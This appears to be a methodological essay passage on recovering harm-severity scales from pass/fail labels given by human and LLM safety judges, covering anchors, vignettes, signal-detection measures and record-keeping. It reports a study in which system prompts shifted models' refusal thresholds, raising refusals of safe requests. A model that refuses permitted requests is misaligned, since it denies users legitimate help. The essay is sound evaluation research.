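A change in the judge's threshold is harder to detect from pass/fail labels than from scores. When a rise in the threshold lowers the flag rate from 8% to 5%, only the 3% of outputs between the old and new thresholds get different labels. A random set of 20 outputs has a 46% chance of containing at least one of them, and a set of 100 has a 95% chance. The evaluator can improve the chance of detection by choosing outputs close to the threshold, where a small shift changes more labels.

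If an automated judge has changed or is no longer available, the evaluator can run a new one on the stored outputs of every release. All the flag rates then come from the same threshold, though it differs from the original. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such repairs are often impossible unless the original study kept detailed records. A team that saved only its flag rates can't relabel its releases, because the new judge needs the outputs.

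## Ways to fix the origin and the unit

Pass/fail judgments don't determine where zero lies on the severity scale or how large one point is. The analyst has to get both from other information, such as outputs of known severity, test cases that every rater judges, comparisons between outputs, or answers with more than two categories. Each source depends on an assumption, and a wrong assumption can shift or stretch the whole scale without worsening the fit to the labels.

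### Outputs of known severity

Suppose a Rasch model has placed two anchor outputs at −1 and 2 logits, and the evaluator knows from other evidence that their severities are 2 and 8 points. The anchor at −1 logits fixes the origin, because that position now means 2 points. It doesn't fix the unit. An output at 0.5 logits would have severity 3.5 if a logit were worth one point and 17 if it were worth ten. With both anchors, 6 points correspond to 3 logits, so a logit is worth 2 points and

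severity = 2 + 2 × (position in logits + 1).

The output at 0.5 logits therefore has severity 5. A single anchor would be enough if the evaluator already knew the size of the raters' noise in points.

An error in an anchor's value affects the whole scale. The next table shows what happens if the anchor at 2 logits really has severity 10.

| Position of the output | Severity if the anchor is 8 | Severity if the anchor is 10 |
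|---|---|---|
| −1 logits | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 logits | 5 | 6 |
| 2 logits | 8 | 10 |
| 4 logits | 12 | 15.3 |

The 2-point error shrinks to 1 point halfway between the anchors. It grows beyond the more severe anchor, so the evaluator needs an anchor near the top of the range he wants to measure. Good evidence is hardest to find there, because few outputs have led to a recorded catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that harm rises linearly with logits. An exponential curve fits the same two anchors, rising from 2 to 8 over three logits, but gives the output at 0.5 logits a severity of 4 instead of 5, and the output at 4 logits about 20 instead of 12. A third anchor at 0.5 logits would show which is closer to the truth.

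Anchor values need their own evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, mentions public voting records and direct medical tests as checks on self-reports. For harmful outputs, the equivalent checks would be incident records or controlled trials of whether a set of instructions works. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) object to some survey researchers' use of questions that experts believe everyone understands alike, because this leaves open how the experts know. Anchors taken from other ratings, like the human severities on which Sachdeva and Boudol placed their language models, keep the conventional origin and unit of those ratings.

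Anchors also fail when the judge can't tell them apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six language models rate answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. Some answers were known to be right and others known to be wrong, and these defined the scale of the statistical model. The judges gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 in 97.5% of cases when they could see the benchmark's correct answer, but in only 73.3% when they couldn't. The usual checks on the statistical model's computation looked good despite this.

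The unit is very uncertain when the anchors are poorly separated. If anchors with severities of 2 and 8 were estimated to be only 0.4 logits apart, with a standard error of 0.2, the 95% interval for the size of one logit would run from about 7.6 severity points to several hundred.

Judges also need to see the anchors under the same conditions as other outputs. Guerra and colleagues tested answers from an AI agent that had read other agents' opinions. Showing the judges those opinions changed their ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. An evaluator who adds a note or a reference answer only to the anchors therefore measures a threshold that the judge may not apply to other outputs.

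### Outputs shared between dates

An evaluator without outside values can still put two batches on one scale by having both groups of raters judge some of the same outputs. Suppose two stored outputs were at 0 and 2 logits in March, and September's raters place them at −0.5 and 0.5. One September logit is then worth two March logits, and

March position = 1 + 2 × September position.

A new output at 1.5 logits in September would have been at 4 in March. The evaluator can therefore say that it is more severe than anything in the March batch, if nothing there reached 4. He still can't say how harmful a 4 is, because linking puts both dates on the same scale but doesn't tie that scale to an outside unit. Learning the severity of one stored output would fix the origin for both dates, and learning the severity of a second would also fix the unit.

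Errors build up if the evaluator links each release only to the one before. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, the standard error after nine links is 0.6 logits. Using the same set of outputs at every date avoids this, provided that raters don't recognise them and developers don't train judges on them.

### Vignettes

King and colleagues developed a method that makes people's answers comparable even when nobody knows the true value of any test case. They asked survey respondents to rate themselves and several invented people described in short vignettes. Because everyone reads the same vignettes, systematic differences in their ratings of them reflect differences in how they use the answer options.

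One of their surveys asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The five people in the vignettes all lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours were backing an opposition candidate who seemed certain to win, while Moses, who "suffers in silence", couldn't vote and thought that no one in government cared.

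Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents, who had recently voted their ruling party out. The order reversed when King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of the vignette character Moses.

The same method works for safety raters who judge different outputs. Suppose every rater also judges five test cases, labeled A to E from mildest to most severe. A strict rater flags C, D and E, while a lenient one flags only E. If neither makes errors, the strict rater's threshold lies between B and C, and the lenient rater's between D and E. An output that the strict rater passes is therefore milder than C, and one that the lenient rater flags is worse than D. The evaluator can conclude that the second output is worse, although no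 rater saw both.

With numerical scores, two vignettes are enough to put every rater on one scale. King and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each person stretches and shifts the true scale in their own way but makes no random errors. They set the vignettes at 0 and 1, so that the position of the item being rated is

(score of the item − score of the milder vignette)/(score of the more severe vignette − score of the milder vignette).

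On a scale that sets two vignettes to 0 and 1, a rater who scores them 20 and 60 and scores an output 50 places that output at 0.75. Another rater who scores the vignettes 50 and 70 and a different output 60 places hers at 0.5, although her score was higher. The vignettes make raters comparable, but because 0 and 1 are arbitrary values, the evaluator needs the vignettes' actual severities to report points of harm.

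King and colleagues also describe a statistical model in which thresholds depend on respondents' characteristics, such as their country. Only a sample of respondents need to rate the vignettes, which reduces survey costs. Without any vignettes, a characteristic's effect on people's true level would be hard to separate from its effect on their thresholds.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a rater applies the same standard to the vignettes as to the items of interest. Raters who recognise the vignettes as an audit might judge them more strictly than they judge their daily work. *Vignette equivalence* means that all raters perceive the same severity in a vignette, apart from random error. A chemist might notice that the poison recipe in a vignette omits an essential step, while other raters think it would work. If she passes the vignette for that reason,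 the evaluator will wrongly conclude that she is lenient.

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, devised a test for each assumption. If groups systematically disagree about the distance between two vignettes, they can't be perceiving both vignettes alike. To test response consistency, researchers compare people's self-ratings with detailed objective measurements, which locate the thresholds independently. In a sample of older people in England, the data contradicted both assumptions for physical and mental functioning, though a weaker version of the consistency test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

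Results from other countries are mixed. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, and found violations of both between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held mainly in the African countries except Tanzania, and failed mainly in the Asian countries except India.

Passing the equivalence test doesn't prove the assumption. If one group perceives every vignette as a point milder than others do, the distances between vignettes stay the same, and the analyst will mistake this milder perception for a higher threshold.

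A more direct test of consistency uses people's own cases. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, members of an internet panel described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of themselves. If response consistency holds, the two ratings should not differ systematically. A safety team could run the same test by taking outputs a rater has already judged and presenting them to her later as test cases.

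Meeting one of the two assumptions can make the other harder to meet. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, detailed descriptions help people understand a vignette in the same way but make it harder for them to identify with the person described. They may then judge that person by a different standard from the one they apply to themselves. Safety evaluators can largely avoid this conflict because they can use complete real outputs as test cases instead of describing them.

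### Comparisons with reference outputs

Raters can also answer the question "Is this output worse than X?", where X is a reference output. If a rater compares the two perceived severities, her own threshold drops out, and X takes its place. The probability that she calls output i worse is

F((θ_i − θ_X)/v),

where v is the typical size of the error in a comparison. If the evaluator knows the severity of X, the comparison works like a judgment with a known threshold.

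An evaluator can also estimate v by comparing an output with two references of known severity. Suppose raters call the output worse than a reference of severity 5 in 69.1% of comparisons and worse than a reference of severity 8 in 15.9%. With normal errors, the output lies 0.5v above 5 and 1v below 8. The 3 points between the references therefore equal 1.5v, so v is 2 and the output's severity is 6. The evaluator can choose the next reference based on earlier answers, much as an engineer adapts a sensor's thresholds, but here the adjustments are in units of severity.

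Comparing outputs of unknown severity only with each other gives only their relative severity, because adding 10 to every severity leaves the differences between them unchanged. A tournament of ten outputs can show which is worst, but its results would look the same whether all ten were rude jokes or workable plans for mass poisoning, as long as the distances between them were the same in units of v. Teams that rank systems only by asking which of two answers is safer can't tell from those results whether the winner is safe enough to release.

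Comparisons also have a threshold. Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, analyse comparisons whose answers range from a strong preference for one item to a strong preference for the other. Their results show that setting the boundary between the two sides at zero fixes the origin of the scale of differences but not its unit. This assumes that the rater does not habitually favour either side. An answer's position can influence language-model judges, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders.

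### Two reference classes

Many safety benchmarks contain items that experts have sorted into acceptable and harmful but have not rated for severity. Signal-detection theory can use these classes to separate a judge's threshold from her ability to tell the two classes apart.

Suppose the severities that a judge perceives follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation. Take this standard deviation as the unit and the mean of the acceptable class as zero, and let d′ be the mean of the harmful class. The judge flags everything that she perceives as above k. Her hit rate H is the share of harmful items she flags, and her false-alarm rate FA is the share of acceptable items she flags:

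H = Φ(d′ − k) and FA = Φ(−k).

Let z be the inverse of Φ. Then z(H) = d′ − k and z(FA) = −k, and subtracting gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

This distance between the classes measures how well the judge discriminates between them. The criterion c is her threshold measured from the midpoint between the classes:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A negative c means that she is strict.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
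|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Judge 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |

The judges distinguish harmful from acceptable items about equally well, but judge 2's threshold is about one standard deviation lower. On a set with equal numbers of acceptable and harmful items, judge 1 would flag 50% and judge 2 would flag 74%.

These thresholds are positions relative to the two classes. If the evaluator also knows that the classes have mean severities of 2 and 8 points, those two values fix the origin and the unit of the scale. Judge 1's threshold is then 5 points and judge 2's is 2. A benchmark with more borderline items would give the same judges a lower d′, so evaluators can't compare values of d′ from different sets of items.

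The assumption of equal standard deviations often fails. Suppose perceived severity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the acceptable class, and mean 2 and standard deviation 1.67 in the harmful class. With a threshold of 0, the formula gives a d′ of 1.2. If the judge raises her threshold to 2, it gives 2.0, although she perceives the items as before. An evaluator would think the judge had become better at discriminating when she had only become more lenient.

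Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal standard deviations on three small language models that answered factual questions. He used the probability each model assigned to its answer as its confidence, and varied the confidence cut-off to get many pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. If the standard deviations were equal, a plot of z(H) against z(FA) would have a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. An evaluator can run the same check on a safety judge if they record graded scores or confidence, because each level supplies another cut-off.

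Cacioli also tried to shift the models' thresholds by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This moved the thresholds, but it also changed the models' measured ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing the temperature therefore does not adjust a judge's strictness alone.

### Thresholds in model refusals

A language model that refuses some requests can be treated as a judge, with each refusal counted as a flag. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used d′ and c to examine what changes when a developer rewrites a model's system prompt. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, such as those telling the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification. Each type had a vague version, an explicit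 version, and an explicit version that also told the model what to do in doubtful cases.

The type of instruction mainly affected the threshold, c. The average c fell from 0.553 under instructions to answer to 0.302 under instructions to refuse, and it fell for every model. The average d′ varied only from 2.25 to 2.46, and the direction of the differences depended on the model. At a d′ of 2.35, the drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

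Clearer instructions also lowered the threshold. The average c fell from 0.506 for vague versions to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a rule for doubtful cases. The corresponding d′ values, 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, did not differ significantly. An increase in refusals of unsafe requests under clearer instructions would therefore reflect a stricter model rather than one that was better at recognising danger.

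Several features of the study limit this conclusion. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal standard deviations. They tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests but the three proprietary ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30. A small language model classified the responses, and a panel of models decided the labels it was uncertain about. The resulting labels agreed with a human rater's in 69% of a sample of 105. They also counted a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so d′ measures how refusals differ between safe and unsafe requests rather than whether the model detects harm.

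### Graded scales

If a system's severities follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, an error-free judge with threshold τ flags a share Φ((m − τ)/s) of its outputs. The flag rate therefore reveals only (m − τ)/s, even if the evaluator knows τ. A scale with three categories has two cut-offs, and the shares below them give two equations. Let z₁ be the z-value of the share below the lower cut-off, and z₂ the z-value of the share below the upper one. With the cut-offs at 0 and 1,

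s = 1/(z₂ − z₁) and m = −z₁ × s.

Two systems judged on such a scale might produce these results:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | z₁ | z₂ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 | 69.1% | 15.0% | 15.9% | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A judge who flagged only severe outputs would report 15.9% for both systems. The extra category shows that system 2 is milder on average but more variable. If severity is normally distributed, system 2 also produces more of the most severe outputs, with 6.7% above 2 on this scale compared with 2.3% for system 1.

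This last inference depends entirely on the assumed distribution, because no cut-off lies at 2. Logistic distributions that fit the same shares put 3.4% and 7.4% of the outputs above 2, so the ratio between the systems falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Bond and Lang's objection to happiness scales also applies, since three categories can't rule out a distribution that reverses the order of the means. More categories allow a partial check of the assumed distribution. If both systems are judged with the same three cut-offs, the evaluator has six shares and only five unknowns, so the normal distribution could fail to fit the data. To learn about the worst outputs without relying on an assumed distribution, the evaluator needs a cut-off among them.

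The gain also depends on raters sharing their cut-offs. Cheng and colleagues assume that the hidden values follow a known type of distribution, such as the normal. They prove that, when an item has more than two answer categories, fixing its first and last cut-offs also fixes the origin and unit of its scale. If the cut-offs are free, each item has its own origin and unit. Each rater in a safety evaluation could likewise have private cut-offs.

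Private cut-offs bring the original ambiguity back. Suppose one group of raters judges system 1 and another judges system 2. If both groups have cut-offs at 0 and 1, the systems differ as in the table. But if the second group has a narrower "moderate" category, with cut-offs at 0.5 and 1, its results fit a system with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, identical to system 1. A written definition of each level may bring the raters' cut-offs closer together, but checking whether it has requires both groups to judge some of the same outputs.

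The scale with fixed cut-offs, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute, takes its zero and unit from the positions of the cut-offs, not from amounts of harm.

### When the reference shares the judges' errors

Evaluators often use a set of human scores as the standard for automated judges, instead of individual outputs of known severity. This works poorly if the humans and the judges make the same mistakes. For example, if both overlook coded racist language, they will agree that outputs containing it are harmless.

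Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether the data can reveal such shared mistakes. He uses "anchor" for a set of reference scores that may themselves contain errors. In his model, each judge's score is the sum of the item's true quality, an error that all judges share, and an error of the judge's own. Each set of reference scores also contains some amount of the shared error. He studies the correlation between a reference set's total error and the judges' shared error, which analysts usually assume is zero.

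With continuous scores, two judges and two reference sets are enough to calculate this correlation, except in a special case where the formula fails. With ordinal scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the correlation is not identifiable no matter how many reference sets the analyst adds. Each new set adds data but also has its own unknown scale. Sunkavalli constructs two versions of the model that produce identical data, even though the correlation is 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other. Knowing that one reference set is free of the shared error doesn't reveal the correlation for another.

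The negative result concerns only this correlation. It doesn't rule out using ordinal ratings to learn about the order of outputs, or using outputs of known severity to fix a scale. If the judges' scores are ordinal but at least three reference sets are continuous, the correlation becomes identifiable, at least among nearby values. Assuming that three or more ordinal reference sets are equally reliable also makes it identifiable, but that assumption can't be tested from the data.

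The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, who supports the negative result with an algebraic argument and numerical checks for two, three, four and six reference sets. His estimator has not yet succeeded on a real panel without special help. When six language models scored 499 answers, the data failed his test of whether the statistical model was suitable. He had built three artificial reference sets to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, but the uncorrected estimates were 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, the last of which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

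### Response times

Raters who give the same label may take different amounts of time to choose it. The economists Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) proposed using response times as extra evidence in surveys with few answer categories. Their central assumption is that people answer faster when an item is further from their threshold. For example, a rater would hesitate over an output just above her threshold but immediately flag a plan for mass poisoning.

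If raters answer faster when an output is further from their threshold, response times can help to separate outputs that every rater flags. When a rater flags one output after two seconds and another after five, the faster flag suggests that the first is more severe. Among outputs that she passes, a faster answer suggests a milder one. Response times alone give only an order on each side of the threshold. To convert seconds into points, the evaluator needs outputs of known severity to show how response times fall with distance from the threshold, and he has to assume that the same relationship holds for the other outputs.

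A simple way to test whether faster flags indicate greater severity is to ask raters for a pass/fail label and then for a finer score. Among the flagged outputs, raters should have been quicker to flag those they scored as more severe. The evaluator should compare texts of similar length and difficulty, because a detailed poison recipe takes longer to read than an insult, and should compare response times within each rater, because some people are generally slower. Severe material might even slow raters down because it is upsetting, in which case the method would place the worst outputs closest to the threshold.

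A language-model judge's response time depends mostly on the hardware and the length of its answer. The probability it assigns to the word "fail" is a more natural counterpart to a human rater's response time, but the evaluator would have to test in the same way whether that probability rises with severity.

### What evaluators should record

An evaluator who can't afford anchors or graded scales today can still collect what a later analyst would need to recover severity. The minimum is:

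- **The outputs and their prompts.** Store passed outputs as well as flagged ones, with the version of the system that produced them.
- **Every individual label.** Record who gave it and when, with any score or confidence behind it, the cut-off applied and any verdict that the software couldn't read. Majority votes and flag rates discard the information about individual thresholds.
- **The judging conditions.** Keep the policy, the instructions and the exact version of any judge model. Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting what each judge saw and giving results for each judge separately. Record how outputs were assigned to raters too.
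- **Judgments of a common set of outputs.** Have every rater judge the same set at every date, mixed in with ordinary work and unmarked. It should include outputs near the policy line and others far above it.
- **The evidence for any known severity.** Note its source and margin of error, so that a later analyst can recalculate the scale if the value turns out to be wrong.

If the outputs are kept, experts can estimate the severity of the common set years later, and those estimates will apply to every batch linked to it. But the human raters have to judge that set at the time, because nobody can later measure the threshold a rater was using then.
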